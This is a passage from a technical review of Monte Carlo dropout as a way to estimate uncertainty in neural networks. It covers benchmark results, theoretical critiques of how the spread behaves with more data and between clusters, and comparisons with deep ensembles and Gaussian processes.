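This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant, so the training data need no labels for the noise. If a prediction misses by 2, the loss is 2.0 at $\hat\sigma^2=1$, 1.19 at $\hat\sigma^2=4$ and 2.32 at $\hat\sigma^2=100$. For one example, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. The gradient with respect to $\hat y$ is $(\hat y-y)/\hat\sigma^2$, so examples with high predicted noise influence the fit less. In practice the network outputs $\log\hat\sigma^2$, which can take any value and avoids division by zero.

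MC dropout then gives a mean and a noise variance on every pass, and the predictive variance becomes

$$v=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(\hat y_t-\mu)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat\sigma_t^2.$$

For classification, Kendall and Gal add Gaussian noise with a learned variance to the inputs of the softmax and average the resulting probabilities over many draws. This takes little compute because the network runs once and only the last step needs sampling.

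They tested the method on labelling every pixel of an image and on estimating depth, using dropout at a rate of 0.2 after each convolution and 50 passes. For depth they used absolute errors instead of squared errors, which they found usually works better in vision. On CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, the overlap score was 67.1 for the plain network, 67.2 with MC dropout, 67.4 with learned noise and 67.5 with both. On the Make3D depth dataset, learned noise cut the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. Adding MC dropout did not reduce the relative error further, and it raised the RMSE from 3.93 to 4.08. On these tasks, most of the gain in accuracy came from the learned noise.

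The two kinds of uncertainty are less separate than the formula implies. When Kendall and Gal discarded the most uncertain pixels first, models with only learned noise and models with only MC dropout gave very similar curves. Kendall and Gal suggest that a network that models only one kind partly compensates for the lack of the other.

### How many passes, and at what cost

The error in the predictive mean falls as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of passes. With 10 passes, the standard error is about a third of the spread among passes, which is often good enough. The variance is harder to estimate. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of their variance is about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 47% for 10 passes, 20% for 50 and 4% for 1,000. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also found, in a model of radiation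 therapy, that a few passes gave a stable mean and further passes mainly reduced the noise in the variance.

Ranking predictions by uncertainty requires less precision than estimating each variance. In *CheXmask-U* (2025), a study of landmarks on chest X-rays, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.52 with 10 passes, 0.59 with 50 and still 0.59 with 200. The run time for 255 annotations rose from 32 to 142 to 557 seconds. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Maganti saw little benefit beyond 20 or 30 passes. So 30 to 50 passes seems a reasonable default for ranking, but applications that need an accurate variance for each input should use more.

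Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, which would keep the running time the same as for standard dropout. Gal describes doing this by filling a batch with copies of the same input, each with its own mask. This only works if there is spare memory. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, and they report that 50 passes often made such networks 50 times slower, which would be 7.5 seconds per image.

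If only the last few layers have dropout, the earlier layers need to run only once per input. Maganti compared 30 dropout passes with six passes on flipped and rotated copies of retinal images. The six passes were 3.1 times faster and also better at separating wrongly predicted pixels from correct ones, with a score of 0.881 against 0.722, where 0.5 is chance. But the network had dropout only before its final layer. The comparison therefore shows little about dropout throughout a network, and an implementation that reused the earlier layers' output could have avoided most of the computation in the dropout passes.

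Other work aims to reduce the number of passes. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) replaces sampling with a single pass that approximates the mean and variance directly. On small regression benchmarks, it gave similar results to MC dropout with 10,000 passes. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the sampling but estimates the same quantities with less computation.

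### The first demonstrations

Gal and Ghahramani began with about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the series and made predictions for the later part, using 1,000 passes to draw the plots. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, standard dropout predicted 0 with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout was also wrong there, but the spread of its predictions had widened, as had that of a Gaussian process fitted for comparison.

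With rectified linear units, the spread of the predictions grew with distance from the data. With tanh units it stayed bounded, and the plot had to show eight standard deviations to make the tanh spread visible. The implied noise precision was $10^5$, so nearly all of the spread came from the dropout masks. Networks that started with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same spread by the end of training.

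A related test on solar irradiance data removed sections from the middle of the series. The dropout network filled the gaps well, and the spread of its predictions widened inside them, but it was still overconfident. In one chapter of his thesis, Gal describes underestimated uncertainty as no real concern in practice, but in the next he uses the irradiance result to demonstrate its dangers. Later work tested more systematically how the spread behaves away from the data.

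For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer only. They showed it 12 images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last, and made 100 passes on each. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax inputs for the competing classes overlapped, and the softmax outputs were scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They suggest having a person label such images. The test illustrates the method clearly, but it uses only one digit and includes no score.

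Gal also tested LeNet with dropout after every layer, as the Bayesian derivation recommends. With the usual scaled weights, this network had a very high test error on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Averaging 50 passes through the same trained network gave a lower error than any alternative, including dropout in the fully connected layers alone. Srivastava and colleagues had found little difference between scaling and sampling, but they had not tested convolutional networks. When Gal cut the MNIST training set to a quarter, the conventional network began to overfit, but the network with dropout after every layer did not. With 1,875 training images, both overfitted.

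### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, so it has to try unfamiliar ones. The standard approach, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated value. Thompson sampling draws one plausible model from the posterior and takes the best action under that model. A dropout network can do this with one forward pass per decision, without computing a variance.

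Gal and Ghahramani compared Thompson sampling using dropout with epsilon-greedy exploration in a simulated two-dimensional world, where an agent with nine simple eyes and five possible actions gained reward for reaching red circles and lost it for reaching green ones. Both agents used the same small network, except that the Thompson sampling agent's network had dropout at a rate of 0.1 before every weight layer. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because its masks still made it try other actions, while the epsilon-greedy agent had almost stopped exploring.

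The early gap depends partly on how quickly the baseline reduced its share of random moves. That share fell from 100% to 5% over 200,000 steps, so the baseline was bound to be slow at the start, and a faster schedule might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also had no agent that combined dropout with epsilon-greedy, so it cannot separate the effect of Thompson sampling from the effect of dropout on training.

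### Ten regression datasets

The main quantitative test used Hernández-Lobato and Adams's 2015 benchmark of ten datasets, which range from 308 to more than 500,000 examples. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with Graves's 2011 version of variational inference and with probabilistic backpropagation, Hernández-Lobato and Adams's own method. Both represent uncertainty about each weight explicitly. Probabilistic backpropagation keeps a Gaussian for every weight and updates its mean and variance as data arrive.

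Most of the networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. Because they were small, the dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data, with $\tau$ tuned on validation data. The table shows results for six of the datasets and abbreviates variational inference as VI and probabilistic backpropagation as PBP.

| Dataset | Examples | RMSE: VI | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: dropout | Log-lik.: VI | Log-lik.: PBP | Log-lik.: dropout |
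|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy | 768 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Year | 515,345 | 9.03 | 8.88 | 8.85 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

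Dropout had the highest log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its RMSE was lowest on seven, tied to two decimals on two others, and slightly worse than probabilistic backpropagation's on Yacht. Some of the differences are small. On Boston housing, the two methods' RMSEs differ by 0.04, and each has a standard error of nearly 0.2. Running times were similar. On one dataset, dropout took 276 seconds per split, including the search for $\tau$, and probabilistic backpropagation took 220.

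In a control experiment on Boston housing, the same procedure without dropout gave an RMSE of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59. A plain network with a well-chosen noise level and no uncertainty about its weights therefore nearly matched probabilistic backpropagation, which scored −2.57. Adding dropout to the plain network raised its log-likelihood by 0.13. The score depends mostly on a good fit and a sensible constant noise level, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether the spread is larger where the network has less information.

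In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani corrected the standard errors for dropout, which had been about 4.5 times too large. The standard error of the RMSE on Boston housing, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.19. The factor is close to $\sqrt{20}$, so they had probably reported the standard deviation across the 20 splits instead of the standard error of the mean. The correction made dropout's results look more reliable, but Bui and colleagues had already used the uncorrected errors in a larger comparison that year. According to Gal, they found that a sampling method based on noisy gradient steps did better than dropout on five datasets and worse on the other five, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best on average. Both sampling methods took much longer to run than dropout.

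### Training the baseline for longer

Gal and Ghahramani had trained dropout for 400 passes through the data to keep its running time close to that of probabilistic backpropagation. In the same update, they reported that training ten times longer or adding a second hidden layer improved the results considerably. Some later papers nevertheless trained their own methods to convergence and compared them with the 2016 scores, or with other methods that had beaten those scores.

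Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, reran dropout on nine of the datasets, training for 4,000 passes through the data. In one version they kept the earlier way of choosing $\tau$ and the dropout rate, and in the other they searched over both, using a fifth of the training data for validation. The table compares the log-likelihoods with those of PBP-MV, a version of probabilistic backpropagation that also models correlations between weights.

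| Dataset | Dropout, 2016 | Ten times longer | Two hidden layers | Tuned, 2018 | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.37 | −1.25 | −1.64 |
| Boston housing | −2.46 | −2.39 | −2.34 | −2.40 | −2.54 |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.48 | −1.21 | −1.01 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.94 | −2.82 | −2.93 | −3.04 |
| Protein | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.70 | −2.87 | −2.77 |

Tuning mattered most on Energy, where it halved the converged network's RMSE from 1.08 to 0.54. This is probably because the earlier search evaluated each $\tau$ after a short run, when errors were still large, and so favoured a low precision. Since weight decay is inversely proportional to $\tau$, this also regularised the network too strongly. The tuned score of −1.21 is better than the −1.34 that Nalisnick and colleagues obtained by tightening the bound, which supports the suspicion that their gain over the published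 baseline came partly from training.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that dropout outperforms or competes with several methods whose developers had claimed to beat it, and that on the datasets where it does not lead, it is second only to PBP-MV. Their results don't fully support the second claim, because in log-likelihood at least one method besides PBP-MV beat tuned dropout on Energy, Protein, Naval Propulsion and Yacht. They also took the competitors' scores from the original papers without rerunning the methods, so the comparison may now favour dropout, whose settings they had newly tuned.

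The column for two hidden layers also suggests that a higher score on these datasets is weak evidence of a better posterior, because changes to the architecture can matter as much as the choice of inference method. On Protein, the second layer raised dropout's log-likelihood by 0.17, enough to overtake single-layer PBP-MV. On Concrete, adding the layer improved dropout's log-likelihood more than tuning did.

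## Does the spread grow where there is no data, and shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate and stay large where there are none. Scores on small benchmarks hardly test either property, so critics of MC dropout have tested it on problems simple enough to solve by hand or with a trusted reference method.

### Repeating the data

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that a fixed dropout rate gives a spread that need not shrink. A model with one weight $m$ and noise-free data is enough to show it. Suppose $y=2x$ at every training point, the mask keeps the input with probability $p$, and weight decay is negligible. The squared error at one point, averaged over masks, is

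$$p\,(2x-mx)^2+(1-p)(2x)^2.$$

The second term does not contain $m$, so $m=2$ is the best value for one data point or a million. At $x=10$ the network then outputs 20 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p=0.9$ the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 6. In general,

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,mx}{p\,mx}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is one third at $p=0.9$, whatever the number of data points. The correct spread is zero, because a single noise-free observation at any $x\neq0$ already determines the weight.

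*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that, for any architecture and any loss, duplicating the data does not change the dropout spread. Dropout training minimises the loss averaged over masks and over the dataset, plus a regulariser. Copying every data point a thousand times leaves that average, and so the optimal weights, unchanged. An agent that explores by dropout therefore behaves the same whether it has seen its data once or a thousand times. Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived, but it fits the simulated agent of Gal and Ghahramani, whose dropout masks still made it try other actions after it had stopped improving.

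The lemma assumes that the regulariser stays fixed, as well as the dropout rate. Foong and colleagues point out that, for a fixed prior, the KL condition requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. A user who follows the Bayesian derivation would therefore get a different network after duplicating the data.

In the one-weight model, the spread grows as data accumulate. With $N$ copies of $y=2$ at $x=1$, noise variance 1 and prior length-scale 1, the best weight is $m=2N/(N+1)$. At $p=0.9$, the standard deviation of the masked weight is $0.3m$, which rises from 0.30 at $N=1$ to 0.59 at $N=99$, while the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.10. More data weakens the weight decay, so the weight grows, and the noise from the mask grows in proportion.

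### Redundant units

Nobody uses a network with one weight, and in a larger network the noise from many units can partly cancel. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a sum of $K$ weights, each with its own mask, that has to predict a set of targets with average $\bar y$. They corrected Osband's formula for the optimal weight along the way. The averaged squared error includes the variance of the output, and for a given mean the variance is smallest when all the weights are equal. The optimum is

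$$w=\frac{\bar y}{Kp+1-p},\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp+1-p)^2},$$

and the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Kp)}$. At $p=0.9$ this is $1/3$ for one unit, $1/30$ for a hundred and $1/300$ for ten thousand.

Foong and colleagues use the same cancellation for arbitrary functions. They place $L$ copies of a network side by side, each with its own masks, and average the outputs. This keeps the mean and divides the variance by $L$, so a wide enough network can have an arbitrarily small spread at any fixed dropout rate.

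This reply shows that a fixed rate doesn't force the spread to be large, but the spread still doesn't depend on the amount of data. The formula doesn't include the number of observations, because training spreads the weight evenly over all $K$ units however few observations there are. With 100 units, $p=0.9$, targets averaging 2 with noise variance 1, and a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, dropout's standard deviation is about 0.067 at any $N$. The exact one is 0.32 for 10 observations, 0.067 for about 225, and 0.01 for 10,000. Dropout's spread is therefore too narrow below about 225 observations and too wide above that.

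Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with $K=500$ and 3,200 targets averaging 10. The targets had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. The last column of the table gives the variance of the exact posterior for the average, assuming known noise and a flat prior.

| Dropout rate | Noise in the targets | Variance, formula | Variance, measured | Variance, exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
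| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The measured spread follows the dropout rate and barely responds to a hundredfold change in the noise variance. The gaps between formula and measurement probably arose because the trained weights were not quite equal, since unequal weights with the same sum give a larger variance. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gaps to sampling noise, but they drew a million passes, far too many for sampling noise to turn 0.050 into 0.076.

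The formula also makes the standard deviation proportional to $\bar y$. If a network predicts a temperature near 20 °C, its spread would be almost 15 times wider with the same data in kelvin, where the value is 293. An output offset removes this problem but can cause another. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on 32,000 noisy samples of a constant function. With an offset in the last layer, training moved all the weights to zero and the offset to the constant, so the network had no spread. Without the offset, the network had a constant spread, which was larger at higher dropout rates. On noise-free curves, again without the offset, the spread rose and fell with the height of the curve.

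They conclude that the amount of data does not affect the spread, but they never varied it in the non-linear networks, so their evidence for this is the linear formula. They recommend using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later non-linear layers can dampen the scaling. This conflicts with the variational derivation, which puts dropout before every weight layer.

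### Changing the rate

The dropout rate can change with the amount of data. Gal and colleagues accept the criticism of fixed rates and call fixing the rate a degeneracy. The network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which spoils the fit. With Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate, the epistemic standard deviation on their synthetic linear data fell as the data grew from 10 points to 10,000. Osband and colleagues grant that this improves the approximation asymptotically, but say it does not guarantee how fast the spread converges or how close it comes to exact inference. In the one-weight model, for example, the spread shrinks much too fast when the rate is learned.

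Most users tune the dropout rate by hand, and the results can be sensitive to it. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), LeNet-5's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.3 points higher on the training data than on the test data at a rate of 0.01, 1.4 points higher at 0.1, and 7.7 points lower at 0.2. The paper chose 0.1 for LeNet-5 but 0.05 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where even 0.1 performed badly. Nemani and colleagues also found that the uncertainty estimates were unstable when they changed the dropout rate, the number of training epochs or the size of the network. Tuning this way mostly favors rates that fit the data well, so a well-tuned rate may still give the wrong spread.

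*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a larger network, trained on each of ten subsets of 137,593 radiographs, ranging from 1% of the images to all of them. The standard deviation over 30 dropout passes, averaged across eight findings, was lower with more training data at every epoch. This doesn't contradict the lemma about duplicates, because new radiographs carry information that copies do not. But at every training set size the spread also followed the validation loss, falling at first and then rising late in training as the network overfitted. An exact posterior would not widen while the data stayed the same. In this study the spread seems to be a useful sign of how well the network generalises, rather than a strict measure of uncertainty about the weights.

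### Between two clusters

If the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them, predictions should be less certain in the gap. Foong and colleagues proved that, for some networks, no dropout distribution can produce this extra uncertainty.

Their theorem covers a fully connected network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, an independent mask for each hidden unit, and no dropout on the inputs. The variance of this network's output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them.

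The proof takes a few lines. Write the output as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$, $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, and $w_i$ is its randomly masked output weight. Since the masks are independent and the first layer has no noise,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other. This function is convex, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex.

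The result holds for every width, keep probability and setting of the weights, so changing the prior, optimiser or training objective cannot avoid it. This includes switching to an alpha-divergence if the dropout distribution stays the same. The result extends to any activation function whose square is convex, which excludes tanh.

Data on both sides of a gap correlate the weights, so that their errors cancel at the data but not in between. Dropout's masks are independent, so they cannot represent this correlation. For example, take two ReLU hidden units, $\psi(x+1)$ and $\psi(x)$, with output weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and suppose there are data at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ but not at $0$. The output at $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$ is $0$, $w_1$ and $2w_1+w_2$. If $w_1$ has variance $v$ and $w_2$ always equals $-2w_1$, the output variances are $0$, $v$ and $0$, so the variance is nonzero only at the point in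 the gap. If the weights keep the same variances but vary independently, the output variances are $0$, $v$ and $8v$, so the variance is largest at a data point.

Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so a convex variance is not always wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore examined the exact posterior in this model. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to fit a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in a plane, and compared it with the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width. The two were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than near them. MC dropout was as confident in the gap as at the data. In a separate test, they trained a dropout network directly to reproduce a variance curve with a bulge in the middle, without a Bayesian objective, but its variance came out convex and almost flat.

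Dropping the inputs as well, as the original derivation does, breaks the convexity, but the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds the origin. Many users centre their data at zero, so the origin often lies between clusters.

The theorem matters most when inputs have few dimensions. In high dimensions, the region strictly between training points can have a very small volume, and Foong and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's practical consequences are less obvious.

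### What depth allows and what training finds

A theorem by Foong and colleagues shows that a second hidden layer removes the convexity limit in principle. In their construction, one group of units produces the mean. Two further units in the second hidden layer both compute the same value $a(x)$, and their output weights are $+1$ and $-1$. When the mask keeps both or drops both, they contribute nothing, and when it keeps only one, they add or subtract $a(x)$. Their average contribution is zero and their variance is $2p(1-p)\,a(x)^2$. The earlier layers can shape $a(x)$ freely, so the spread can be made large or small in any region of the input space. Many redundant copies of units in the first hidden layer keep the noise there small.

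Ordinary dropout training does not favor such a pair of units. With $p$ fixed, the objective contains only weight decay and the squared error at the training points, averaged over masks. The pair does not change the mean, can only add variance at the training points, and increases the weight decay term, so deleting it always lowers the objective. The spread in the gap does not enter the objective, so it is a by-product of how the network fits the data on either side.

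Experiments by Foong and colleagues are consistent with this. They started two-layer networks from weights that already matched the mean and variance of a Gaussian process whose variance rose, as it should, in the gap between the data. They then shifted the loss to the standard dropout objective in steps of 10% and finished with 100,000 iterations on that objective alone. The rise in variance disappeared, and they conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible.

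They also trained networks of one to ten hidden layers, with a dropout rate of 0.05, and divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by dropout's at 300 points along the line through the two clusters, so a ratio of 1 means agreement. In the gap, dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and at the clusters it was somewhat underconfident. Adding layers did not help. A prior with smaller weights reduced the overconfidence in the gap but worsened the underconfidence at the data, and clusters placed at random in five dimensions gave similar results. The comparison is weaker for networks deeper than two layers, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was impractical there and the only reference was the infinite-width Gaussian process.

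Gaussian approximations that treat the weights as independent did badly in the same tests. Foong and colleagues proved a related, looser bound for these approximations in networks with one hidden layer. Along certain line segments, the variance in the middle cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses both properties. It trains a model on a few labelled examples, adds a label for the example with the least certain prediction, retrains and repeats. Foong and colleagues tried this on Naval, a regression dataset with 11,934 points and 14 inputs, which they chose because approximate methods had failed on it. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, so many points fall roughly between others. Each run began with five random points and added 50. The table gives the final test RMSE on normalised data, where always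 predicting the average would score about 1.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain points | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random points | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, most uncertain points | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random points | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing uncertain points cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third of what random choice gave. For a dropout network with one hidden layer, it made the error three times as large as random choice did. For deeper dropout networks, the two ways of choosing points gave about the same error, and in the best case, with three layers, choosing uncertain points was about 10% better. The dropout networks also had larger errors than the Gaussian process when points were chosen at random, so some of the gap between the methods comes from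 how well they fit the data.

The one-layer dropout network failed because its spread stayed high around clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept returning to them. This is not quite the reason the theorem suggests, since the network did sometimes pick points near the centre. Osband described the same failure to shrink with data, but here it occurred on a real dataset with no duplicated points and with weight decay set by the KL condition.

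### A curve with a gap

Djupskås and colleagues ran a plainer test in December 2025. They generated data from

$$f(x)=\sin(4x)+r_0+r_1x+\left(r_2+\tfrac12\right)x^2,$$

with $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and $x$ between −1.3 and 1.3. They left out every training point between −0.5 and 0.5, and used 15, 50 or 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 rectified linear units, with a dropout rate of 0.15 on the hidden layers only. One reference was a Gaussian process. The other was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of tanh units, whose weights they sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

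All three methods fitted the curve better as the number of points rose. The two reference methods had narrow 95% intervals where there were data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere, at all three dataset sizes. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened it both at the data and in the gap, so its width still did not indicate where data were missing.

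A second test used a function of two inputs, with ripples inside a circle that held no training points. The dropout network needed 10,000 points to fit the training data about as well as the Gaussian process did with 500. The Gaussian process's variance was larger inside the circle than outside, but the dropout network's variance was the same in both places, although its errors inside were large.

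These are small networks, with 32 or 124 units per layer, and all the tests used the same dropout rate. Tuning the rate separately for 15 and for 150 points would presumably have changed the overall width of the interval. It is less likely to have changed the shape, since Foong and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in the gap with a different rate, width and weight decay. The comparison also mixes architectures, since only the sampled network used tanh units. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method, and in the version they published in January 2026 they say only that dropout's estimates "may not be as reliable" as those of traditional Bayesian approaches.

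The flat interval also contrasts with the carbon dioxide series of Gal and Ghahramani, where the spread of a network of rectified linear units grew with distance from the data. The variance formula above allows for both results. The output of a rectified unit keeps growing in the direction in which the unit is active, so far enough from the data the masks switch ever larger contributions on and off. This growth comes from the shape of the unit, so we can infer little from it about the spread in a gap in the middle of the data or just past their edge.

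Djupskås and colleagues found that it helped to train the dropout network from several random starting points and pool the predictions. These predictions were similar where there were data and differed where there were none, so the pooled interval widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much as the Bayesian references did. Pooling networks without dropout gave a shape even closer to the Bayesian one, so nearly all of the widening came from the different starting points rather than the masks. Pooling required a separate training run for each network.

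## How does dropout compare with ensembles and sampling on larger tasks?

On small regression problems, researchers can compare each method with a trusted reference posterior. Image classifiers and language models are usually too large for such a reference, so comparisons on them mostly score predictions, using accuracy, test log-likelihood and expected calibration error (ECE).

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it gives its chosen class a probability of 80%. To compute ECE, sort the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by that probability, the confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

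$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If 200 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 170 of them are correct, and confidence matches accuracy in every other bin, the ECE is $0.2\times0.10=2\%$. A classifier that always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero but is useless, so ECE should be reported with accuracy or log-likelihood. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better.

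Averaging over dropout passes tends to lower ECE because it softens predictions. For example, two passes that return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, but their average, (0.6, 0.4), has a confidence of only 0.6. Large networks are often overconfident, so almost any softening helps them. Temperature scaling, which divides the softmax inputs by one number chosen on held-out data, softens predictions without extra passes. If dropout cannot beat it, the improvement in ECE is little evidence that the spread across passes tracks model uncertainty.

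### Why separate training runs differ more than masks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles, which average separately trained networks, in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Two years later Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested ensembles, dropout and variational inference on increasingly distorted data, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and ensembles held up best. They saw little gain beyond five ensemble members or four dropout passes, as Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*

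The usual explanation comes from Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019). Networks trained from different starting points reach solutions that disagree in their predictions as well as in their weights, while dropout masks only vary the weights around one solution. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each member's error at some input has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation $c$. The average of $T$ members then has an error variance of

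$$c+\frac{1-c}{T}.$$

If the members' errors have pairwise correlation $c=0.5$, averaging four members reduces the error variance to 0.63 of a single member's. With $c=0.9$, four members reduce it only to 0.93, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.9. Extra dropout passes take little compute, but averaging them cannot remove an error that all the masks share.

A good score on corrupted images is evidence that a method predicts well under shift, but only weak evidence that it is close to the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern image and text networks, which takes too much computation for ordinary use. The resulting average beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles on test data like the training data, but did surprisingly badly on shifted data. The predictions of deep ensembles differed noticeably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,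 though they were closer to them than those of standard variational inference were.

Early results on ranking errors were also mixed. In selective classification, a network declines to answer when its confidence is low, and the test is how fast its error rate falls as it declines more often. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, cite a finding that the plain softmax probability beat MC dropout on this test on ImageNet. In their own experiments, they applied four methods, including dropout, to the last layer alone. As a group, these methods beat an ordinary network on ImageNet, and treating the earlier layers as uncertain too added little. *VOLTA* (2026) lists several later comparisons that favour ensembles, including one in which ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than dropout did.

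### Image classifiers

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They tested on ordinary images, the same images corrupted at the most severe of five levels, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Besides dropout and a four-member ensemble, they included BatchEnsemble, whose members share one weight matrix and differ only in learned vectors that scale its inputs and outputs. The last column gives the share of house-number images accepted as CIFAR-10 images when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

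| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.24 | 3.4% | 55.8% | 2.55 | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.21 | 2.1% | 57.8% | 2.05 | 25.1% | 32.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.15 | 0.7% | 57.5% | 1.68 | 20.6% | 19.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.23 | 3.2% | 54.7% | 2.36 | 30.8% | 29.7% |

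Dropout achieved about a third of the ensemble's gain in NLL on ordinary images and a little over half of it on corrupted ones. It did not help in rejecting images of house numbers. The mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree, fits the explanation of Fort and colleagues. Dropout passes disagreed less than ensemble members did, and the relative gap widened as the inputs became less familiar. They disagreed about 60% as much on ordinary images, half as much on corrupted ones and 44% as much on house numbers.

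A dropout mask is a special case of BatchEnsemble in which the input scaling consists of random zeros and ones. BatchEnsemble's learned scalings started out different but ended up producing nearly the same function, with even less disagreement than random masks gave. Both methods seem to be limited mainly by sharing one weight matrix.

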